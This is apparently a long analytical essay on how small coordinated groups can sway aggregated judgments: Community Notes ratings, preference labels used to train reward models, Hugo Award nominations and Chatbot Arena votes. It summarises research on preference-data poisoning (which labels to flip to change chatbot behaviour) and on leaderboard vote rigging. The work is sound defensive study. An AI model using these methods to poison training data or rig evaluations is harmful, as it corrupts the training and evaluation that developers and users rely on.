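Nobody knows for certain which real notes deserve publication. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating 20,000 notes, each with an assigned true helpfulness and true bias, and 10,750 raters. The raters produced about 1.84 million ratings, in proportions that matched X's data. The researchers ran X's open-source algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the true values.

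Even when all raters were honest and not polarized, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 30–40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%, so scarce ratings probably explain many of these failures.

The researchers then added a coordinated group. Its members rated most notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful notes that had a particular bias, as a political group might to protect its own side from correction. The algorithm began to publish fewer of the targeted notes when the group made up about 5% of raters. At about 20%, it published none of them, while other helpful notes were almost unaffected.

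For comparison, a group would need a third of the votes to reverse a 75/25 split under majority rule. The two figures measure different things, because a note needs more than majority support to be published. Still, the 20% figure does not show a clear improvement over ordinary voting when the group wants to block something.

### Why the rater filter failed

Community Notes filters out unreliable raters. The algorithm first scores the notes using everyone's ratings and gives each note a provisional label. It then removes raters whose ratings match those labels less than about two-thirds of the time, and scores the notes again.

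Truong and colleagues found that this filter removed almost all the bad raters when there were few, but stopped removing them once there were enough to change the provisional labels. Suppose a bad rater has judged 20 helpful notes falsely and ten unhelpful notes honestly. If the provisional labels are correct, the rater matches only a third of them and is removed. But if false ratings have pulled the 20 helpful notes below the publication threshold, those notes are labeled "needs more ratings", and the filter ignores them. The rater then matches all ten remaining labels and stays.

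When the bad raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest, even while it still caught much of the coordinated group. Other filters have the same problem when they score people by their agreement with a result that manipulators have influenced.

Repairing the filter might not be enough, however. When Truong and colleagues switched it off, the results hardly changed. The filter had failed to protect the notes, but most of the damage to the scores came from the false ratings themselves.

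Bad raters did not need to coordinate to do this damage. In another test, each one independently gave false ratings to all helpful notes, whatever their bias. When these raters made up only about 12% of the total, the algorithm collapsed and every note it published was unhelpful. When they gave false ratings only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of raters to cause the collapse.

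The threshold may be lower partly because these raters attacked twice as many notes. A coordinated group of 20% that targets half of the helpful notes falsifies about 10% of all ratings on helpful notes, compared with 12% for the uncoordinated raters. Someone who rejects only one side's notes also looks like a supporter of the other side, so the model can attribute some of the false ratings to bias more easily than it can for someone who rejects good notes from both sides. The simulation did not test these explanations separately.

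### Diversity and polarization

Truong and colleagues also varied how the honest raters behaved. In some simulations, raters were polarized into two distant camps, and in others they rated only their own side's notes or only the other side's. Depending on the combination, the coordinated group needed between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of its targets. The system was most resistant when raters were not polarized and chose notes without regard to bias.

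This is consistent with the case for bridging, because diversity and polarization are different things. The algorithm needs diversity among the people who rate each note. Suppose many raters approve a note, but all belong to camp A in the earlier example. Their approval could mean that the note is helpful or only that it appeals to their camp. Because the model penalizes helpfulness more heavily than bias, it would give the note a helpfulness of only about 0.20 and a bias of about 0.79. X would not publish the note, even though every rating was favorable.

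Polarization moves the camps further apart, which can reduce support for even a good note. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.45 and a bias of 0.45 is just good enough to publish. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, a mild opponent with average leniency and a bias of −0.25 would almost always call this note helpful, but an equally lenient opponent with a bias of −1 would do so less than 1% of the time. If one distant camp approved the note and the other rejected it, its estimated helpfulness would be at most about 0.33, too low for publication. Notes that still pass may do so by a small margin, which a small group could erase.

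Selective rating had a less consistent effect. When all raters were honest, a preference for rating the other side's notes reduced errors. But when a coordinated group was present, a preference for either side's notes made the group's task easier. The 5% figure also comes from extreme settings, in which selective raters never rated notes from one of the two sides. Most real communities are probably less divided than that.

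### From simulated raters to real notes

These percentages are hard to apply to X directly. The June 2025 dataset contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 people and 20% about 231,000. A real group might need far fewer, because volunteers on X can choose which notes to rate, while the simulation assigned its bad raters to notes at random. But real attackers would sometimes misjudge which notes were truly helpful, whereas the simulated ones always knew.

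Laprevotte used a reconstruction of X's core algorithm to calculate how many accounts with an existing rating history a group would need to change the outcome for each real note. The notes came from two samples of 10,000, one of published notes and one of notes still waiting for a decision.

| Coordinated accounts | Published notes they could suppress | Pending notes they could promote |
|---|---|---|
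| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

As in the example with two camps, suppression is much easier than promotion. These are estimates for the core algorithm, not a record of successful attacks. Laprevotte's reconstruction approves only about 60% of the notes that the real core algorithm published, and the calculation excludes new ratings from honest people in response to the change.

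Laprevotte also proposes a different rule, under which a note can appear if its support is stronger than that of several notes X has already published. Adding this rule to the core algorithm cut the share of notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%.

### Fabricated disagreement

The algorithm infers people's outlooks from their past ratings, so coordinated accounts can make themselves look like opponents. When they all approve the same note, they appear to be opposed groups in agreement. Selvam and colleagues tested this against the core algorithm with real data from X. Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% could rise above the publication threshold with fewer than ten such ratings. The figure was 7.0% when the accounts' apparent views stayed within a range the researchers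 had achieved in simulation.

This paper is the closest thing to a reply from X to Truong and colleagues' work, which it mentions but does not dispute. It stresses that the core algorithm is only one part of the system. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes alike, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note must have at least four favorable ratings from each side of the bias scale, although accounts that pose as opponents can meet this requirement.

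X has since added a check that makes it harder for a group to choose its targets. The company asks randomly selected contributors to rate a note and calculates a separate score from their ratings. If this score differs too much from the overall score, X does not publish the note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that with 1% of contributors in the sample, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. The check blocks suspicious notes, so it protects against false promotion more directly than against suppression.

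Evidence from Meta is more limited. The company told its Oversight Board that it had not detected any coordinated gaming of its Community Notes program, but coordinated ratings can look like honest ones, so manipulation may have gone undetected. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) cites the 5–20% range from Truong and colleagues and concludes that Meta had not shown its safeguards to be adequate. The Board advised Meta to leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of the expansion, at least at first.

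### Divisions the algorithm does not measure

New raters are also a problem because the algorithm has little history on them and places them near zero on the bias scale. Goyal and colleagues point out that such raters look neutral, so their ratings count almost entirely towards helpfulness. The algorithm also gives every rater equal weight after accounting for bias.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose past ratings follow the estimated helpfulness of notes, after removing the effect of bias. They tested this on 45 million ratings from 2024, replacing some raters' answers with partisan, random or uniformly favorable ones. The corrupted raters' average weight fell to between about 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters stayed at 1 or slightly above. The method also reduced the effect of coordinated attacks on particular notes. They present it as a defence against simple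 attacks and do not guarantee that it stops strategic ones. A group could rate honestly most of the time to gain weight, then use that weight to manipulate the results.

Bridging can also fail when honest people agree for a bad reason. The Oversight Board warns that two opposed groups could agree because they share a prejudice against a minority. The algorithm also measures only one division, which may not be the one that matters most in a given country. An expert the Board consulted gave the example of raters who divide over a soccer star instead of politics.

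The same limitation could help a coordinated group whose members come from both sides of the measured divide. A drug company's employees and investors, for example, might include both liberals and conservatives. If the algorithm measured only political disagreement, their approval of a note praising the company would look like agreement between independent people, even though they shared a financial interest.

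## Whether a trained reward model behaves like a vote count

The flip threshold is based on counting the votes for each preference pair separately. A reward model instead gives each response a score, so the size of a majority matters as well as which response it favors. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a label on one pair changes the scores of responses that nobody has compared. That the size of the majority matters seems at first to count against the idea that disagreement helps manipulators.

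### A smaller shift that reverses the order

Suppose a coordinated group makes up 5% of the labelers comparing two responses and always chooses the one that fewer honest labelers prefer. If the reward model fits the labels exactly, the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the vote under the Bradley–Terry formula. When honest labelers split 95/5, the group cuts the gap from 2.94 to 2.23. When they split 52/48, the gap goes from 0.08 to −0.02. The group changes the gap about seven times as much when honest labelers mostly agree, but it reverses the ranking only when they are closely divided.

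Two papers by the same researchers help explain the difference. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied how altered labels affect DPO, which doesn't use a reward model. They assumed a simple model that scores a response by adding up weighted features, in which reversing one label shifts training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. They show that something similar holds for reward models of this kind.

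The flatter the loss is around its lowest point, the farther that push moves the scores. In the formula from Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the curvature is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that one response wins. P(1 − P) is 0.25 at an even split and 0.0475 at 95/5, so one altered label moves the scores about five times as far on the pair where people agree.

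The first of these papers also gives a minimum number of labels that an attacker must alter, which grows in proportion to how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. Suppose the data consist of N labels on a single pair, and the attacker wants the two scores to be equal. Ignoring any penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, the minimum is then N(p − 1/2) altered labels, the same threshold as in a simple vote count.

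### How optimization magnifies a small gap

Users see the chatbot's answers, not the reward model's scores, and the chatbot's training can turn a tiny score gap into a large difference in behavior. If training reached the exact optimum, the chatbot would give each response with a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For two responses with equal starting probabilities, the odds are exp(gap/β). A β of 0.05 multiplies the gap by 20 before the exponential. In the divided case, the odds for the honest majority's choice fall from about 5:1 to 0.6:1. In the agreed case, that choice remains almost certain.

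| Honest split | Score gap without the group | Score gap with a 5% group | Chatbot gives the majority's choice, without the group | Chatbot gives the majority's choice, with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 83% | 38% |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 98% | 86% |
| 75/25 | 1.10 | 0.91 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95/5 | 2.94 | 2.23 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This magnification also happens without manipulation. In the first row, 52% of honest labelers like a response, and the chatbot gives it 83% of the time. The group benefits because the process already turns narrow majorities into lopsided behavior.

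The figures depend heavily on β and on the starting model. With a β of 1, the chatbot would reproduce the vote shares, and the group would only lower the majority's choice from 52% to about 49%. If the starting model already favored that choice by 10:1, a β of 0.05 would keep it ahead, with odds of about 50:1 without the group and 6:1 with it. Baumgärtner and colleagues instead kept only the highest-scoring response. With two responses, that method depends only on which one scores higher, so a gap of −0.02 helps the group as much as a gap of −2.

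Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models often exaggerate narrow leads, so real reward models may not produce such small gaps. A group that reverses a narrow lead could gain a large score advantage even before the chatbot's training begins.

### Votes on features

A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it learns how much weight to give features such as length, tone or political slant. It learns a feature's weight from every pair whose responses differ in that feature, so the labelers of those pairs are in effect voting on the feature together.

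Suppose many pairs contain two equally good replies, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and honest labelers split evenly between them. The reward model learns a weight of zero on slant. If a group supplying 5% of the labels always picks the left-leaning reply, those replies get 52.5% of the votes, and the model learns to score them about 0.10 higher than equally good right-leaning ones. It does this even on prompts that no one in the group has seen. With a β of 0.05 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot would then choose the left-leaning reply over an equally good right-leaning one about 88% of the time. If honest labelers had preferred right-leaning replies by 60 to 40, the same group would have raised the left's share only to 43%, and the model would still score right-leaning replies higher.

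Honest agreement about which reply is better does not prevent this. Suppose the replies also differ in quality, and honest labelers ignore slant and pick the better one 95% of the time. The better reply leans left in half of the pairs. With the group's votes included, it wins 95.25% of the labels when it leans left and 90.25% when it leans right. A model that adds a score for quality to a score for slant fits both results if quality is worth 2.61 and slant 0.39. The group's effect on the slant score is almost four times what it was when the replies were equally good, because the same change in vote share requires a larger change in score when labelers mostly agree.

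The better reply still wins every pair by a wide margin, so a developer who checked majorities would see nothing wrong. The slant would appear when the chatbot chose between replies of equal quality. Honest labels protect a feature only if they push its weight in the opposite direction from the group's labels. Indifference to a feature protects it no more than an even split does, so a group can succeed even when honest labelers don't disagree.

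Learning across prompts can also weaken a group's influence. In the grieving user example, six votes decided the result on one prompt. If the dataset also held 1,000 honest labels on similar prompts, with 60% favoring secular replies, six extra votes would barely change the weight on religious content. The model might then score the secular reply higher even on the prompt where the group had won the vote. A group that can win a vote count by changing the result on one pair therefore has to label many similar pairs to change a trained model.

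Theoretical results are similar for attackers who add new pairs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes how many poisoned pairs an attacker needs to steer a model to a chosen target. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. In that respect, the attack is more like a vote against a clear honest majority than like the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

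### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

Votes on different pairs combine through features, and also when a model compares many responses to the same prompt. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what a reward model learns when its input lacks something that affects people's choices, which they call hidden context. The labeler's identity is usually one example, because the input includes the prompt and the responses but not who judged them.

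They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a labeler prefers it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival ranked below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. The result still holds with a penalty on large scores, which shrinks the gaps between scores but does not change the order.

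Under these assumptions, a reward model behaves like a vote count, but votes on other pairs can determine which of two responses ranks higher. Suppose 100 labelers compare every pair among ten responses to the grieving user. Sixty rank the secular reply first and the religious reply second, and forty rank them the other way around. All 100 rank the other eight responses below both. The secular reply wins 60 comparisons against the religious one and 800 against the rest, for a total of 860. The religious reply wins 840.

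Now three of the religious reply's supporters mark the secular reply as worse than each of the eight poor responses. The secular reply loses 24 wins and falls to 836, so the religious reply comes first. The three still compare the two leading replies honestly. In a simple vote between those two, they could not have gained anything by lying.

Disagreement still makes this easier. If honest labelers had preferred the secular reply by 95 to 5, it would have led by 90 wins. Overcoming that lead would take 12 such labelers, but only five people would prefer the religious reply. The false labels would also be easy to notice, because each would contradict everyone else's view of an obviously poor response. If honest people disagreed about the other eight responses too, the false labels would be harder to notice.

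Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers have an incentive to misreport under this rule, but they did not test an attack. In a small synthetic experiment, the learned scores closely matched the Borda count. They also trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels. A model trained on both sets of honest labels did so for 25.1%, an intermediate rate that one would expect if the model were combining votes.

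Real data collection does not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Developers often compare a few responses per prompt and may choose pairs that the current model cannot easily separate. A response's position then depends on which responses it was compared with, and a labeler who could influence the choice of pairs would have another way to affect the result.

### What label-flipping experiments found

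Experiments with flipped labels test whether these effects appear in large models. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot write longer answers by flipping 5% of the labels in a dataset where people had judged which of two responses was less harmful. For their attack, RankPoison, they started with pairs in which the preferred response was shorter. They kept the pairs whose two responses received almost equal scores from a clean reward model, then flipped the labels on those with the largest difference in length.

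The attack made the chatbot's average answer 36% longer, up from 63.1 to 85.6 tokens (words or word fragments). The reward model changed less. Before the attack, it scored the longer response higher in 41.5% of test pairs, a slight bias against length, compared with 50.2% afterwards. Its accuracy at recognizing the safer response fell by only one percentage point.

A cruder version of RankPoison flipped randomly chosen labels among the pairs where the shorter response had won. This resembles a lobby whose members follow a simple rule whenever they can, without analyzing the dataset. Answers still grew to 73.5 tokens on average. The cruder attack was easier to notice, because the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison.

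Wang and colleagues then used the same method to promote exclamation marks. Flipping 5% of the labels raised the rate at which they appeared in the chatbot's answers from 1.7% to 76.3%. People's judgments of harmlessness probably gave little consistent evidence for or against exclamation marks. The reward model's weight on them would then have been near zero and easy to change, although the study did not measure this.

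In the study, longer reinforcement learning made the chatbot more vulnerable to a poisoned reward model, which gives some support to the idea that optimization magnifies errors. Rando and Tramèr's chatbot, by contrast, was harder to corrupt than its reward model. A real training run may stop well short of the formula's optimum or never sample the responses the attacker wants.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker with a more specific goal, which is to raise or lower the score of one particular response. To promote a response, the attacker flipped the labels on pairs in which a similar response had lost. On a safety dataset of about 30,000 pairs, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, was enough. This worked even when the target was the response that a clean reward model scored lowest, though the researchers ran this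 experiment only once.

They attribute the result partly to the dataset, which contains many nearly identical responses to a limited set of prompts. Changing a few labels on responses similar to the target can therefore control the target's score. Honest labelers clearly disfavored the target, so the attack did not depend on a close split and worked more like an attack on a rarely rated subject.

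The effect persisted after reinforcement learning. The clean chatbot gave one randomly chosen target less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels raised the success rate to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%. Other tasks were harder to attack. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, the best attack succeeded only slightly more than half the time with 10% of the labels flipped. For product recommendations, the attack needed about twice as many flipped labels to succeed every time against a simple linear model as against a neural network.

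More recently, *SAFER* compared ways of choosing which labels to flip, using reward models trained on about 102,000 pairs about safety. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into interpretable features, to find 32 features related to safety. They then flipped the pairs in which the preferred response was most clearly safer according to those features. The table shows the larger of two models' safety scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

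| Share of labels flipped | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen by reward-score difference | Pairs chosen by safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 94.7 | 93.2 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 94.5 | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 93.9 | 87.8 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 93.9 | 81.1 | 75.1 |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen labels did more damage to safety than flipping about 5,000 at random. The targeted attack was also hard to spot in an ordinary test, because with 5% of the labels flipped, the model's score for general chat was 90.5, slightly above the original 89.1. Choosing pairs by reward score instead reduced the chat score to 54.5.

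Training settings can also change the outcome, which has no counterpart in a vote count. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts each false example. They calculated upper limits on the damage for several simple learners, including a linear reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness and correctness. The same share of false data could do more harm under some combinations of learning rate and penalty on large weights than under others. A developer who updates a model every week on new feedback gives attackers more chances to adapt than one who trains on a fixed dataset.

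### Whether ambiguous pairs have more influence

These experiments mostly suggest that flipping clear pairs has more effect than flipping ambiguous ones, the opposite of what one might expect if close splits made manipulation easier in trained models. *SAFER* did the most damage by flipping the clearest cases. When Wang and colleagues removed the restriction to pairs with similar scores, answers grew to 116.1 tokens instead of 85.6. But the reward model's safety accuracy fell by about four points instead of one, and 16.7% of the chatbot's answers were harmful. Restricting the attack to nearly tied pairs made it weaker but harder to notice.

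This fits the theory in the second paper by Yang and colleagues, where the effect of flipping a label depends on how much the two responses differ in their features, not on how much people disagreed about them. The model learns more about a feature from a pair with a strong contrast, so reversing that pair's label does more harm. Rando and Tramèr compared random pairs with clear-cut ones and found no consistent advantage for either.

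However, none of these results directly tests whether disagreement helps manipulators. A small difference in a model's scores is an unreliable sign that people disagreed. These attackers also chose among existing labels, often with access to the whole dataset, while most labelers can judge only the pairs they receive. A lobby that votes on every pair it receives could still reverse mainly the close ones.

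None of the label-flipping studies varied how much honest labelers disagreed while keeping the attack the same. Each started with one set of honest labels and changed which or how many labels the attacker flipped. The closest evidence is Hardt and colleagues' resume experiment with random labels, but it used a classifier rather than a reward model.

### Why tolerance of random errors does not settle the matter

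Reward models can tolerate a fair number of random labeling errors. In *SAFER*, when 5% of the labels were flipped at random, the larger model's safety score fell by only about one point and the smaller model's rose slightly, though both models lost about five points on general chat. A coordinated group of 5% could do more harm, because coordinated errors don't partly cancel out as random ones do.

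The next table compares random errors with coordinated changes on a single pair, assuming that the reward model fits the labels exactly. Each changes 5% of the labels. Random errors affect votes for either response equally often, while the coordinated changes all favor the less popular response.

| Honest split | Original score gap | After random changes | After coordinated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
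| 52/48 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.12 |
| 95/5 | 2.94 | 2.25 | 2.20 |

When honest labelers agree, random and coordinated changes have almost the same effect on the vote share, because nearly every random change takes a vote from the majority. When labelers are divided, random changes almost cancel out, so coordinated changes have about 25 times as much effect as random ones. Tests with random errors are therefore least informative about coordinated manipulation on the pairs that most divide honest labelers.

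Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if honest errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then, under a mild further condition, a reward model still ranks responses by their average value to the labelers. A coordinated group breaks the same-distribution assumption because its false labels favor particular responses. For example, in their cruder attack, Wang and colleagues chose pairs at random, but every label they flipped favored length, and the answers became longer.

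Developers who expect labelers to disagree can also miss the damage. Wu and colleagues argue that a developer may blame a drop in test accuracy on ordinary differences of opinion, and that even a loss of more than ten percentage points may not make people distrust the data.

Honest errors may not be random. In the harmfulness ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale than the more consistent half. The researchers could not use demographics, politics or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent. If such errors already push a result in one direction, a coordinated group pushing the same way needs fewer labels to change it, and a group pushing the other way needs more.

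## Organised groups in awards, leaderboards and live chatbot feedback

If scattered or closely divided votes help organised groups, there should be real cases in which a small united group defeated a divided majority. The best-documented case involves a literary prize. Chatbot leaderboards and user ratings are closer to the data that train reward models, but most of what researchers know about manipulating them comes from simulations.

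### How slates filled the 2015 Hugo ballot

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the annual Hugo Awards in two rounds of voting. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) describes the rules used in 2015. In the first round, each member could nominate up to five works per category without ranking them, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists. In the second round, members ranked the finalists to choose a winner.

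In 2013 the novelist Larry Correia used a blog to urge readers to register and vote in the Hugo Awards. Other bloggers joined in, and the campaign became known as the Sad Puppies. In 2014 it published a slate, a list of works for supporters to nominate. Few people followed the slate, so only a few of the works reached the final ballot, and none won. In 2015 the writer Brad Torgersen published a new Sad Puppies slate, and the writer and editor Theodore Beale published an overlapping one called the Rabid Puppies.

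The 2015 slates filled all five places in seven of the 17 categories. In six others, every eligible slate work became a finalist, and other works got places only because the slates listed fewer than five. The remaining four categories had a total of five finalists from outside the slates. Some slate finalists later withdrew or proved ineligible, which let other works into two of the seven categories the slates had filled.

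The slates' supporters were a minority. Quinn and Schneier, who had access to the anonymized ballots, give Best Novelette as a roughly typical category. About 300 of its 1,044 voters (29%) nominated more slate works than other works, and about half of those nominated only slate works. Supporters therefore made up 14% to 29% of the category's voters, depending on how strictly one defines the group.

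Among the other 71%, about 740 voters, fewer than 3% nominated any slate work, but the group did not agree on alternatives. Voters in the category nominated 149 different works at least three times each, and only 24% of the majority nominated any of the five most popular works from outside the slates. About 300 slate supporters therefore faced only about 180 people who had backed a leading alternative.

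This is an example of the many-options argument. Members of the majority had read different things and liked different works, which was enough to let a much smaller group win. The slates may also have brought in people who would not otherwise have voted. Quinn and Schneier point out that a slate lets people nominate works they have not read, because they share the views of whoever compiled it.

### The majority's response

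In the second round, works from outside the slates won in 11 categories. The only slate work to win was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which had so many nominations that it would almost certainly have been a finalist anyway. In the other five categories, the members chose "No Award", an option on every final ballot. They had chosen it only five times in the previous half-century.

The members still disagreed about which works were best, but they agreed that they did not want the slates to win, and the second round let them vote on that directly. The drawback was that five categories had no winner. A labeler who must choose between two responses cannot reject both.

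The convention's members also considered E Pluribus Hugo, a new way of counting nominations that Quinn had proposed in an online discussion started by Schneier. Each ballot has one point, divided equally among the works it nominates. Each round of counting compares the two works with the fewest points and eliminates the one that appears on fewer ballots. Its share of each ballot's point then passes to the remaining works on that ballot, and the rounds continue until only the finalists are left.

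Suppose 200 slate supporters all nominate the same five works, and four other works each have 110 supporters who nominate nothing else. Under the old rule, the slate would take all five places, because each of its works has 200 nominations. Under the new rule, each slate work starts with only 40 points. The two lowest works are always slate works until four of the five have gone, so the slate gets one finalist instead of five. (This assumes that the slate works' totals differ by a vote or two, so that they don't tie.)

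The rule did much less on the real ballots. Quinn and Schneier recounted the 2015 nominations, except in one category where voters had written titles too inconsistently to recount. The slates would have lost one finalist in each of six categories and two in each of two others. Every recounted category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates, but the slates would still have taken four of the five places in Best Novelette. Schneier writes in *Analyzing EPH* that the rule "cannot save the Hugos from slate voting" and reduces a slate's finalists by about one.

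The rule can only give the majority a share in proportion to its votes still in the count. Most of the majority's ballots in Best Novelette supported works that had almost no chance, so their points dropped out during the count. Quinn and Schneier calculated how many extra nominations the majority would have needed to gain one more finalist in that category under the new rule. Members would have needed only 14 if they had coordinated them carefully, but about 600, roughly 40 times as many, if they had spread them as they spread their other nominations.

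Quinn and Schneier also added invented voting blocs to the 2014 nominations, which the slates had barely affected. In one kind of bloc, every member cast the same ballot. The other kind copied the 2015 slate supporters, some of whom nominated only part of a slate or added other works. The table shows what share of all voters each kind of bloc needed to reliably win a given number of finalists.

| Finalists won | Old rule, united bloc | Old rule, realistic bloc | New rule, united bloc | New rule, realistic bloc |
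|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10.5% | 14% | 26% | 27.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 12.5% | 17% | 36.5% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 | 19% | 39% | 54% | 69.5% |

Under the old rule, a united bloc of about a tenth of voters could choose most of the finalists. The real slates swept several categories with less support than the 39% in the table. Quinn and Schneier attribute this to the few people outside the bloc who also nominated slate works.

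The convention's members approved the new rule by 186 votes to 62 in 2015, but it needed a second vote the following year. Beale's 2016 slate therefore competed under the old rule and took most of the nomination places. According to Electowiki's *E Pluribus Hugo*, the members gave their final approval in 2016 and first used the rule in 2017. The rule does not seem to have kept popular works from winning. In the later data that *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020) examined, the winner was always among the seven works with the most nominations.

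### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two answers without knowing which chatbots wrote them. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, much as developers do when they train a reward model, and ranks the chatbots by score.

A high rank is valuable. By October 2026 the site, now a company called Arena, was valued at $3.1 billion and sold AI developers analyses based on its users' feedback, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). People also bet on the rankings. Accrue lists $302,000 in trades on which company would have the top model at the end of one September.

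To help or harm a particular chatbot, an attacker must first work out which answers it wrote. This is easy, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). With well-chosen prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts recognized most target models with over 95% accuracy. In simulated attacks on the top five models, pushing the fourth-ranked model down to fifth took 163 false votes, or 0.8% of the votes it already had. Pushing the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125, or 4%.

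The attacker would need many more prompts than votes, because the site chooses the two chatbots at random and the target seldom appears. The 163 votes required about 10,000 prompts, and the 3,125 votes required about 196,000.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this waste. Suppose an attacker wants to lift chatbot T above a close rival, R, but the site shows two others, X and Y. If R owes part of its score to wins over X, a vote for Y lowers X's score and makes those wins count for less. A vote between two other models can therefore affect the order of T and R, much as false votes against poor responses helped the religious reply under the Borda count.

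The test used about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the total, the attack lifted models from about 92nd place to 82nd on average. Voting only when the target model appeared raised it about four places. The new method still raised the target five or six places when it never appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place on average.

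These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are competing. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to guess them from the text of the answers. The attack gained about five places when the attacker had the full voting records and three with only the published scores.

Both teams told the site's operators about the problem in the summer and autumn of 2024. The operators already limited how often people could vote, looked for suspicious users and used a commercial service to block bots. They then worked with one of the teams on further protection, including user logins and a test to tell people from bots. In the resulting paper, the operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. An anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged votes to win bets, but the operators disputed that such an attack would work, and nobody has publicly confirmed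 the claim.

Min and colleagues tested a defence that discards any vote for a model with only a small chance of winning, based on past results. Even when the filter discarded votes against every favourite with more than a 70% chance, the attack still gained six or seven places. Honest disagreement can protect an attacker because the filter must leave closer contests alone, where many honest people vote for each side. The filter also discards honest votes for the less likely winner.

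### How few votes separate the top models

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they could remove to change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes, removed them and recalculated the scores. In one set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed the top model, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

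In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores because a vote's effect depends on the difference between the actual and predicted results. When a model with a predicted 95% chance of winning loses, its score drops almost twice as much as it would after losing an even contest. An AI judge rated both votes atypical. The visitors may have had unusual tastes, made a mistake or wanted to harm the model, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

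The researchers repeated the test on other leaderboards and on two sports. The table shows how many votes or games they had to remove to change first place.

| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
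| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Near-ties explain much of this. Huang and colleagues found that the order of two models was easier to reverse when their scores were closer. Disagreement among voters can cause a near-tie, but near-ties have other causes too. Removing 17 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking that involved no voters. Two chatbots can also tie when everyone agrees about every answer, for example if one always writes better code and the other always writes better poems.

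MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully written questions and its expert judges both help. It also includes only six models, so the gaps between them are probably wider than on a leaderboard with a hundred or more.

Removing votes tests how fragile a ranking is, but an attacker could not use this method, because visitors cannot delete other people's votes. The test also searches a particular dataset for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. In the simulations that added votes, even the easiest change among the top five took 163 votes. Swapping two nearly equal models may also do little harm, since either could reasonably rank above the other, although it would matter to someone who had bet on the result.

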